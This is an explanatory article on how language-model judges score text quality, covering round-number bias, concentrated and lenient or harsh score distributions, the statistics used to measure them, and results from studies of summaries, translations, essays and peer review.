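# Skewed Scores and Round-Number Bias When Language Models Rate Text Quality

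## How a language model scores a text, and how concentrated scores are measured

For most kinds of text, no formula measures quality. For years, people who build or study text-generating systems counted the words that a text shared with a human-written reference, or paid people to rate it. Many now have a language model score the text. A language model prompted to evaluate a text is a *judge model*. Judge models grade summaries, translations, student essays and chatbot answers, and people use the scores to rank competing systems, select training data and decide whether an essay passes.

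A judge model's *score distribution* is how often it gives each value on the scale over a set of texts. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings of summaries from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Most ratings were between 70 and 100, and the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92. *Round-number bias*, one of several oddities a score distribution can have, is a tendency to give values like 80, 90 or 95 more often than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the text.

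### From the prompt to the number

In direct scoring, the judge model receives one text at a time and returns a number for it. The prompt contains the quality to be rated, the scale and the text. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an influential early method for grading summaries, uses a prompt that begins with a short description of the task. It then gives the criterion with its range and definition (coherence, from 1 to 5), a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand, the article and the summary, in that order. The prompt ends with a form that has an empty slot for the score.

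Prompts differ in how much of the scale they define. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had judge models rate chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity together. Their five-point prompt labels every point, from "very poor" to "excellent". Their 0–100 prompt defines 0 as unusable and 100 as flawless but doesn't describe the 99 values in between.

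A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The token that carries the rating is the *score token*. For some models every number up to 100 is a token of its own; *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, for one, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026)

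 takes GPT-4o's probabilities directly over the number tokens from 0 to 100. Other models write 85 as an 8 followed by a 5, and there the first digit settles the tens before the second one comes up.

Suppose that at $T=1$ the score token for some summary is 90 with probability 0.45, 85 with probability 0.35 and 95 with probability 0.20. Under *greedy decoding*, usually called temperature 0, the program takes the most probable token, so this summary gets 90 every time. Sampling at $T=1$ gives 90 in about 45 runs out of 100. At $T=0.5$ the three probabilities become roughly 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and at $T=2$ roughly 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and very improbable scores stay rare even at $T=2$. If 87 has a probability of one in ten thousand at $T=1$, it comes up less than once in a hundred runs at $T=2$.

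Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely score, makes the scores more concentrated than the probabilities behind them. Two summaries can both get 90 even if the model gives that score a probability of 0.95 for one and a much lower probability for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that this method can turn different distributions into the same score, losing information about their shape. Probability-weighted scores try to preserve that information by averaging the possible scores according to their probabilities.

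Researchers also sample several scores and average them. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had open models grade translations from 0 to 9. They drew ten outputs per translation at temperature 0.7, dropped any that were not numbers, moved out-of-range values to the nearest end of the scale and took the mean. Averaging increases the *nominal granularity* of the scale, the number of different scores it allows. A single integer from 1 to 10 can take 10 values, but the average of ten such integers can take 91, as Stureborg and colleagues point out. A judge model's averages will therefore look less bunched than its single outputs, and histograms from two studies are comparable only if they show the same quantity.

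Temperature affects the spread of repeated scores much more than their mean. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared eleven judge models' essay scores at temperatures 0.7 and 0. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, while the mean score changed by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Many current commercial models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting. The documentation of LiteLLM, a library with a similar purpose, lists an error for non-default temperatures on Claude Fable 5.1. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the company's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling parameters. Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs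 support removed?*, reproduces the error that users get when they request token probabilities from a reasoning model. Such models also write out their reasoning before the score, and the probabilities at the score token depend on that reasoning. Two runs can therefore end in different scores even when each run gives its own score a probability close to 1. Gondara and colleagues used greedy decoding with reasoning switched off, and they limit their claims about score distributions to greedy decoding.

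### Human ratings as a reference

To call a judge model's scores too high or too narrow, one needs human scores for the same texts. For summaries, much of the research uses a single set of ratings. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and gathered summaries of each from 16 summarisation models, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

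- coherence, whether the sentences build on one another or just sit in a heap;
- consistency, whether the source article supports the facts in the summary;
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences;
- relevance, whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

Researchers normally compare judge models with the experts. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the experts scored only 0.41 in their first round. This rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the cases where they differed most, this time seeing one another's scores. The crowd workers scored 0.49, and their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

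Even the expert ratings are an imperfect reference for the *shape* of a judge model's score distribution. The annotators saw the summaries of an article in groups of five, including the newspaper's own summary, whereas a judge model in direct scoring sees one summary alone. The mean of three experts' ratings can take 13 values between 1 and 5, while a single output from a judge model can take only five. The expert scores are also concentrated near the top of the scale. For consistency, a dozen of the summarization models that Fabbri and colleagues list have an expert average above 4.8, so a judge model that reproduced the experts' scores would give mostly 5s.

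The scale in the prompt also has to match the one the human annotators used. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the published G-EVAL prompt for fluency uses a scale from 1 to 3, while the annotators used a scale from 1 to 5 with rather different criteria. When ChatGPT analysed each summary before rating it, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with the human ratings. Means and spreads on the two scales cannot be compared without a conversion.

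### Skew, concentration, leniency and compression

Researchers use these terms loosely. Sato and colleagues, for example, call scores "skewed" when they pile up on particular numbers, but in statistics *skew* is asymmetry of the score distribution, usually with many high scores and a thin tail of low ones. *Concentration* is the piling up of scores on a few values, wherever on the scale those values lie. *Leniency* is a higher mean score than human raters give the same texts, *severity* is a lower one, and *compression* is a smaller spread than the human scores show.

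Any of these can occur without the others. The table below gives scores for ten imaginary texts from humans and from four imaginary judge models, each of which differs from the humans in exactly one way. SD is the standard deviation, which measures spread, and negative skewness means a tail of low scores.

| Rater | Scores for the ten texts | Mean | SD | Different values | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
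| Humans | 33, 37, 45, 46, 49, 51, 54, 55, 63, 67 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lenient judge | 53, 57, 65, 66, 69, 71, 74, 75, 83, 87 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compressed judge | 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 | 50 | 3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Skewed judge | 25, 41, 47, 49, 53, 54, 55, 57, 58, 61 | 50 | 10 | 10 | −1.4 |
| Concentrated judge | 40 five times, 60 five times | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The lenient, compressed and skewed judges all rank the ten texts in the same order as the humans do, so a conversion table could turn their scores back into the human ones. The concentrated judge's scores can't be converted back, because five texts share each score.

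Leniency and compression are comparisons with people, so measuring them requires human ratings of the same texts. Skew and concentration require only the judge model's scores, but the texts themselves may cause them, since a hundred nearly identical summaries deserve nearly identical scores. Giving the same texts to several judge models helps rule this out. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models spread their scores over the range, while two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models clustered theirs near 10. Since the solutions were the same, the difference between the two pairs must come from the judges.

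Correlation with human scores, the statistic that papers on judge models report most readily, does not distinguish these properties. For example, adding 20 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli found correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judge models on a set of Portuguese essays, but their mean scores differed by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. Eleven of the twelve were harsher than the human reference, so judge models can't be assumed to be lenient.

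### The measures

Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the scores, $\bar{x}$ for their mean and $m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^k$ for the average $k$-th power of the distance from the mean, so that $m_2$ is the variance. Then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{m_3}{m_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{m_4}{m_2^2} - 3.$$

Subtracting 3 puts the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, at zero. Both quantities depend on how far the scores lie from their mean. The measures of concentration proper use only the share $p_v$ of all scores that fall on each value $v$. The *mode share* is the largest of these shares. The chance of a *tie*, that two texts drawn at random have exactly the same score, is $\sum_v p_v^2$. And the *effective number of levels* is

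$$D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v\Big),$$

the exponential of the distribution's Shannon entropy. If a judge model uses $k$ values equally often, $D_1$ is exactly $k$, so the measure translates an uneven distribution into the number of equally used values with the same entropy.

Gondara and colleagues report both $D_1$ and a related measure, $D_2 = 1/\sum_v p_v^2$, which is the inverse of the tie chance. $D_2$ gives more weight to the common values and never exceeds $D_1$. Other papers report only the entropy, often in bits, in which case $D_1$ is 2 to the power of the entropy. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports the entropy for each of its judge models, along with the number of different values and the share of the three most frequent ones.

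The number of different values a judge model uses is the most obvious measure of concentration, but it is a poor one because it ignores how often each value is used. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three judge models in the study by Gondara and colleagues, used 37 of the 101 values on the 0–100 scale when scoring 15,406 answers, but four of them (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of its scores, and $D_1$ was only 9.1. The count also depends on the number of texts scored. In random thirds of the same data, it fell from 37 to an average of 28, while $D_1$ changed by 0.02. The count is even less informative on short scales. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 judge models used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four, but these counts would be the same if nearly every score had been a 4.

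The share of scores that are multiples of five is the simplest measure of round-number bias, which the measures above do not detect specifically. If a judge model used all integers from 1 to 100 equally, the share would be 20% (20.8% on a scale that includes 0). In Gondara and colleagues' study, the shares for the three judge models were 74.7%, 95.9% and 99.6%. Any smooth distribution over a few dozen neighbouring values would also put about a fifth of its scores on multiples of five, however high or lopsided it is, so a large excess points to round-number bias in particular.

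### A worked example

In an example with 100 texts scored from 1 to 100, 40 texts get 90, 30 get 95, 20 get 85 and 10 get 80. The tie chance is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$. The entropy is 1.28, and $e^{1.28}$ is about 3.6. The mean is 89.5, $m_2$ is 22.25 and $m_4$ is about 1,171, so the excess kurtosis is $1171/22.25^2 - 3$, or about −0.63.

| Measure | The 100 scores | Every integer from 1 to 100 equally often |
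|---|---|---|
| Mode share | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of levels ($D_1$) | 3.6 | 100 |
| Chance of a tie | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Share of multiples of five | 100% | 20% |
| Skewness | −0.51 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | −0.63 | −1.20 |

The scores are heavily concentrated by every measure that uses shares, and the 100-point scale has in effect shrunk to fewer than four levels. The excess kurtosis does not reflect this concentration. It is below zero, which normally suggests a distribution flatter than the bell curve.

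Sato and colleagues used kurtosis to measure numerical bias when they compared models before and after post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They preferred it to the variance and the interquartile range, arguing that those describe how narrow a distribution is overall but miss local concentration around specific values. Kurtosis works well enough when the scores have a single tall peak. If 90% of the scores are 90 and the rest split evenly between 85 and 95, the excess kurtosis is +7. It is misleading when the scores cluster at several values. A judge model that gave 80 to half of the texts and 90 to the other half would have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible for any distribution. By this measure, its scores would be less concentrated than those of a model that used all 100 values equally.

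Kurtosis depends mostly on the scores far from the mean, because it raises each score's distance from the mean to the fourth power. In the worked example, the ten texts at 80 contribute about 70% of $m_4$, while the forty texts at 90, the biggest heap, contribute almost nothing. Changing a single score from 90 to 10 raises the excess kurtosis from −0.63 to about 50, but raises the effective number of levels only from 3.6 to 3.8. A high kurtosis can therefore come from one stray score, and kurtosis can be low even when the scores sit in four heaps. Sato and colleagues plotted histograms alongside their kurtosis figures, and readers need the histograms to tell which of these a given figure reflects.

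## Which numbers models choose: round values and unused parts of the scale

Stureborg and colleagues' histogram of their 64,000 summary ratings has tall bars at 90 and 95 and shorter ones at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85, with little between them. Almost no ratings fall below 60. Stureborg and colleagues point out that the 1–60 range often goes largely unused in academic grading too.

The histogram pools GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can't show whether both favoured 90 and 95 or each favoured a different number. Stureborg and colleagues print a 1–10 version of the prompt, which includes instructions to be "critical and careful" and to match expert ratings closely. The model has to give its score before its reasons, so it picks the score without having written anything about the summary. Some scores also went unused on the 1–10 scale. When GPT-4 rated four qualities of a summary in a single answer, it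 never gave a 5 for consistency.

More than a year earlier, Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, had found a similar pattern in translation scores. Their method, GEMBA, asks a model to score translated text one segment at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100 that the prompt describes as continuous. They ran it with GPT-4 on about 106,000 segments from a 2022 competition, translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. One prompt follows direct assessment, a common way of asking people to rate translations, and defines only the two ends of the scale. A second follows another human rating scheme, SQM. They ran both prompts with and without a human reference translation and counted how often GPT-4 gave each score. The last column of the table is based on their counts.

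| Prompt | Score of 90 | Score of 95 | Score of 100 | Effective number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment, with reference | 21.3% | 53.3% | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| Direct assessment, no reference | 13.0% | 60.6% | 14.1% | 3.7 |
| SQM, with reference | 27.6% | 44.6% | 8.5% | 4.8 |
| SQM, no reference | 14.5% | 49.4% | 22.8% | 4.2 |

So a scale with 101 values gave GPT-4 the equivalent of four or five. (Kocmi and Federmann write that 80, 95 and 100 make up over three-quarters of the scores under the first prompt. By their own table those three come to 68.2%, and it is 90, 95 and 100 that reach 83.2%.)

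GPT-4 never gave a score of 91, 96 or 97 under any of the four prompts. Near the top of the scale it used every multiple of five and occasionally a 98 or 99, but below 75 it kept almost entirely to multiples of ten. Under every prompt, it gave a score of 40 in about 0.5% of cases and 60 in about 2%, but 50 in no more than 0.1%. Roundness alone would not predict that 50 was rarer than 40 and 60, which are equally round, or that 95 was more common than both 90 and 100.

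Kocmi and Federmann suggest that the scores could be high because the competing systems were strong and produced good translations. This plausibly explains why so little of the scale below 60 was used, and it may apply to the summaries too. It can't explain the spikes, because quality alone would produce them only if tens of thousands of translations deserved a 95 and none deserved a 96.

### Judge models from 2026

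The spikes have persisted across several generations of models. Among the three judge models that Gondara and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave multiples of five for 99.6% of its scores and Qwen3.5-9B for 95.9%. DeepSeek used 37 distinct values across 15,406 scores. At most 21 of those values can be multiples of five, so the other 16 or more account for about 60 scores.

The four scores DeepSeek gives most often differ from those of the older GPT models. All end in 5, none reaches 90, and one is below the middle of the scale. So a judge model can have a strong round-number bias without giving mostly high scores. Models also seem to differ in which kind of round number they give. GPT-4 hardly ever gave a translation 45 or 65, two of DeepSeek's four most common scores.

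A judge model that gives scores such as 83 or 92 doesn't necessarily tell texts apart more finely. The third judge model, Nemotron-3-Nano, gave multiples of five only 74.7% of the time, but its scores agreed least with the reference ratings, which came from GPT-4. It also spread its scores no more evenly than Qwen, with an effective number of levels of 10.6 against Qwen's 12.4.

All three figures are well above GPT-4's four or five levels in the translation test. Gondara and colleagues scored answers from many different chatbots, and these answers probably varied more in quality than translations by strong systems. The higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that judge models have improved.

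Some current judge models use even less of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen3 models' scores for mathematics solutions clustered near 10, more strongly for the model with 235 billion parameters than for the one with 30 billion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judge models' scores with workers' own ratings in a study of AI at work, and one of the judges, a Llama model, gave nearly constant scores. A user can learn almost nothing about the texts from such scores, whether or not the favoured number is round.

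Models do not prefer round numbers in every task. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models avoid multiples of ten when simply asked to pick a number.

### Moving the top of the range

If a model gives many scores of 95 on a 0–100 scale, it may tend to pick the number 95 itself, or it may tend to pick a score near the top, whatever the number there. Scores from this scale alone can't distinguish the two explanations because 95 is always in the same position.

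Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, separated them by changing the ends of the range. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini first answered 2,284 questions and tasks from six test sets, covering mathematics, science, programming, instruction-following and general chat requests. The same model then scored these answers many times over, with a different minimum and maximum in the prompt each time. The prompt asks it to consider correctness, completeness and quality and to return one number within the range. It doesn't explain what any of the numbers mean. To compare ranges, Kim and colleagues converted each raw score $x$ to a common scale:

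$$s = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The table shows the most frequent score on eight of the ranges and its rescaled value. The last column shows the share of answers, averaged over the six test sets, whose rescaled score differed by more than ten points from the same answer's score on a 0–100 scale.

| Range in the prompt | Most frequent score | Share of all scores | Rescaled to 0–100 | Moved by more than 10 points |
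|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 82.1% | 100 | 14.2% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 2.11 to 2.85 | 2.85 | 43.8% | 100 | 14.5% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |

The ranges 6.0–7.0 and 6.2–7.2 make the cleanest comparison because they are equally wide and the answers, the judge model and the rest of the prompt are the same. On the 6.0–7.0 range, GPT-5-mini scored 77.9% of the answers at 7.0, the maximum. On the 6.2–7.2 range, it still scored 58.5% of them at 7.0, although that is only 80% of the way up the range.

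The model usually stayed at 7.0 even when the change of range gave that number a different meaning, as one would expect from a preference for 7.0 itself. If it had only favored high scores, it would have moved up to 7.2. If it had judged these answers to deserve 80 out of 100, it would have given them 6.8 on the first range.

A preference for high scores probably also plays a role, since 7.0 is the highest whole number in the range. GPT-5-mini could have chosen 6.5, which is fairly round and close to the middle. The experiment shows that a model's preference for a particular number can outweigh its preference for the top of the scale when the two no longer coincide.

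GPT-5-mini does not always prefer a round number to the maximum of the range. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the results stayed stable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the many scores of 2.0, a value that becomes 94.6 after rescaling. Their more detailed results show that 2.04 was the most frequent score, at 53.1%, and 2.0 was second. This makes no difference to the stability, because both values rescale to something close to 100, but it shows that GPT-5-mini will often copy an awkward maximum from the prompt. It also did so on the other ranges with two-decimal maximums, and on a range from 0.74 to 15.74 it gave 15.74 in 42.0% of cases.

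In the boundary tests, the top of the scale was the model's most frequent score except when the top was 7.2 or 4.7. These were also the only tops with a single, nonzero decimal, but two cases are too few to tell whether the number of decimals matters. The choice of 4.6 is harder to explain than the choice of 7.0. Kim and colleagues call both values salient, but 4.6 isn't round, and nothing outside the experiment marks it as more salient than 4.7. They say the mechanism remains unclear.

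The 59.2% for the range from 3.7 to 4.7 is also hard to interpret. A 4.6 converts to 90 on the 0–100 scale, so if an answer originally scored 100, it has moved by exactly ten points and shouldn't count as moving by *more* than ten. Either lower scores account for much of the 59.2%, or tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic caused many of the 4.6s to be counted. The result for 6.2–7.2 doesn't have this problem, because a 7.0 converts to 80, twenty points below full marks.

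The scores were also distorted more on some test sets than others. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, 63.8% of the scores for one set of mathematics problems moved by more than ten points, compared with 96.6% for Arena-Hard, a set of demanding chat requests. Deciding that an answer deserves the maximum is presumably easier in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, than in chat, where an answer can nearly always be a little better.

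The language of the instructions also changed which numbers the model chose for the same answers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score English answers from 0.74 to 1.48, with the judging prompt in each of four languages. On the four test sets in this comparison, it gave the maximum score in 33.9% of cases when the prompt was in English, 38.7% in Japanese, 21.9% in Korean and 14.3% in Chinese.

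All of the boundary tests used only GPT-5-mini, and its bias toward 7.0 may not be as strong in every judge model. Kim and colleagues found large differences between models when they gave seventeen judges a range from 0.74 to 1.48. After rescaling, 5.3% of the scores from Qwen3.7-Plus differed by more than ten points from its scores on a 0–5 scale, compared with 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

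### Telling the judge when to give the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first lists every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2, and asks the model to choose one. The second explains that the maximum is for "a fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum is for a completely incorrect one, and values in between are for partly correct ones. The table gives the results for 6.2–7.2, the worst range. A score counts as a disagreement if, after rescaling, it differs by more than ten points from the score the same answer received on a 0–5 scale.

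| Test set | Disagreement, original prompt | With a list of scores | With the maximum explained | Share of 7.2s with the maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 95.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% | 70.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% | 65.7% |
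| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% | 37.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chat requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 24.2% |

Listing the allowed scores had little effect outside mathematics. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini chose 7.2 for only 3.0% of the answers even when the prompt listed it as an option. This makes it unlikely that the model rarely gave 7.2 just because the prompt hadn't made clear that it was allowed.

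Explaining the maximum worked much better and helped on all six test sets, most of all where "fully correct" has a definite meaning. On Arena-Hard most scores still disagreed, possibly because hardly any reply to an open-ended request counts as perfect. The explanation adds only one sentence to the prompt, so it is worth including whenever someone has to use an unusual range. Avoiding such ranges is even simpler, since GPT-5-mini readily gave the maximum on 6.0–7.0 even when the prompt didn't explain it.

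But agreement with the 0–5 scale does not make the scores accurate. On that scale, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum score of 5, so almost anything that makes it give the maximum more often will raise agreement, whether or not the answers deserve it.

The test is weak, because a program that printed 7.2 every time without reading the answers would do better than GPT-5-mini on the measure that Kim and colleagues use. The program would match the 0–5 scale exactly in 78.9% of cases and so disagree in at most 21.1%. With the maximum explained, GPT-5-mini disagrees in about 37% of cases on this range when each test set is weighted by its size.

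The 0–5 scores may themselves be too generous, in which case the remedy makes scores too generous again. To test this, one would have to compare the scores with something other than the same model's earlier scores, such as whether the mathematics answers are right. Kim and colleagues measured how well their judge models separate right answers from wrong ones, but for the two prompt changes they report only the disagreement and how often the model gave the maximum score.

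### Favourites that are not round

Models have other favourite scores besides 4.6 that aren't round numbers. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) collected essays answering three questions in the style of the Thai bar examination, written by 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 judge models graded the same 15 of these essays. They all worked from the question, the official answer and the official grading rules, and could give scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

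Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two of the 21 possible scores, giving 3.5 to nine of the essays and 7.5 to the other six. Across all 150 essays in the study, the only other scores it gave were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. Its average over the 150 was 5.03, although it scored almost none of them close to 5.

These scores are unusual by the examiners' standards, since 44 of the 45 grades the three examiners gave the 15 essays were whole numbers. The essays also don't explain the use of only two scores, because Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used six different scores on the same 15, and GPT-5.4 Pro used eight.

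Haiku also wrote a justification for each grade. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that these were coherent legal analyses of the right length. They conclude that the model had engaged with the essays and that the collapse was in its use of the scale, which they think it had reduced to something like pass and fail. A model can therefore give a sensible justification alongside a grade that carries little information.

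The grading rules suggest another explanation for these particular scores. They sort essays into eight bands, according to whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is, and each band has a range of scores. The judge model first names a band and then picks a score within it. Four of the ranges are 1–2, 2–5, 5–6 and 7–8, and their midpoints are 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, the four scores Haiku used. A model that chose a band and then always took the midpoint would produce these scores without any bias toward the numbers themselves. Its most common scores would change if the bands had different limits.

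## How model scores differ from human ratings of the same texts

The Thai examiners almost always gave whole numbers, so Claude Haiku's grades of 3.5 and 7.5 look odd next to theirs. But favoring whole numbers is also a habit, so one has to know what human scores look like before calling a judge model's scores distorted.

### Human scores are uneven too

People prefer round numbers even when they aren't rating anything. *Large scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* analyses more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of speech and writing, and finds that round numbers are more frequent than others of similar size. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) points out that what counts as round differs between languages. People also have favourites that aren't round. *Can numbers carry social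 meaning?* (Cheshire, 2012) summarises a 2011 study by Nikolas Coupland and mentions that "seventeen" is a frequent brand name, though nothing obvious makes it more appealing than sixteen or eighteen.

The frequency of numbers in speech or on shop signs is weak evidence of how people rate texts. An experiment in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* (Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna, 2022) is more relevant, although it concerned numerical estimates rather than quality scores. Participants who had to state a number favoured round ones, while those who marked their answer on a scale did not and gave more varied answers. A judge model always states a number, so comparing it with people who moved a slider would exaggerate how unusual the model is.

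Human raters can also be too generous or avoid the ends of the scale. Sunkavalli counts both among the classical, extensively documented effects in essay grading. Human scores can be so concentrated that giving every text the same score matches them more often than a language model does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judge models with human labels on several public collections. On HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies, a baseline that always gave the same answer matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three language models in the main test matched it 39.2%, 46.8% and 54.6% of the time.

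Published human scores are often averages over several raters, so they can take more values than a single score. Averaging also narrows the spread. If each of $n$ raters has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two of them correlate at $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If three raters' scores each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlate at 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of about $0.82\sigma$. The average can also fall between the points of the rating scale. A judge model that scored like one of the three raters would therefore use fewer distinct values than the averaged human ratings but have a larger standard deviation. The fair comparison is between a single score from the model and a single score from a person. Averaging ten runs of the same model doesn't make its scores comparable to the human averages,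 because the runs share more of their biases than three different people do.

Rounding can also shift the human scores. For ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up the 46.8% of averaged labels that fell halfway between two levels. That alone raises the average human label by about 0.23 of a level, which makes every judge look slightly harsher than it was.

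### Models are lenient in some studies and harsh in others

Peer review provides a clear case of leniency. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had language models write structured advice on research ideas, using summaries of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They compared the resulting ratings with those of human reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 10, for a test set of 1,000 papers from 2025. GUIDE-7B is a small model they trained on human reviews. The standard deviations in the table are the square roots of the variances they report.

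| Rater | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The ratings based on all four models' advice were higher than the reviewers' ratings, by 0.68 to 1.27 points. A small classifier, rather than the language models themselves, produced these ratings from that advice and each paper's abstract and claimed contributions. The ratings therefore reflect both the tone of the advice and any bias in the classifier. The tone probably contributed to the higher ratings, since the untrained models' advice was largely general praise.

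GPT-4o-mini is hard to classify as lenient or harsh on this evidence, because its results depended heavily on the set-up. It has the highest mean in the table, but it tended to reject every paper when the same researchers ran it inside AI Scientist, another automated reviewing system, with the default settings. In that system, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4% of the papers, while the conference had accepted about 32%.

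Two studies from 2026 also found mostly lenient judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models scored texts above the human average, LLaMA-3-8B by 23.0 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 9.5. Their average absolute errors were 27.7 and 18.6 points. Nearly all of LLaMA's error came from scoring too high, but Qwen often scored too low as well, so subtracting a constant would help Qwen much less.

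*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judge models with human experts on 302 answers, using a rubric that consists mostly of faults to look for. The experts gave an average score of 36.2%. Four of the five judges were lenient, which on this rubric means that they missed faults, while GPT-5.4 averaged 1.1 points below the experts. Grok 4.3 averaged only 2.0 points above the experts because its errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Its scores for individual answers differed from the experts' by 13.0 points on average, the largest gap of any judge.

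Student essays tend to show the opposite. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models grade three collections:

- ASAP 2.0, with 24,728 essays by American school students and one overall score from 1 to 6;
- ELLIPSE, with 6,482 essays and six separate scores from 1 to 5;
- DREsS, with 8,487 essays by learners of English and three separate scores from 1 to 5.

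In all 30 combinations of model, essay collection and prompt, the model's scores were lower on average than the human scores, by 0.05 to 1.57 points. Each essay had one human consensus score per quality, usually an average or an expert's decision between raters. One prompt gave the models only the names of the qualities and the scale, and another gave them the full rubric.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, whose scores agreed best with the human scores. The offset is the model's mean minus the human mean, so a negative offset means the model gave lower scores on average than the humans did.

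| Collection and quality | Human SD | Offset, names only | Model SD, names only | Offset, full rubric | Model SD, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 1.01 | −0.39 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 0.91 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0.56 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.66 | −0.48 | 0.56 | −0.73 | 0.50 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | 0.58 | −0.55 | 0.47 | −0.67 | 0.41 |
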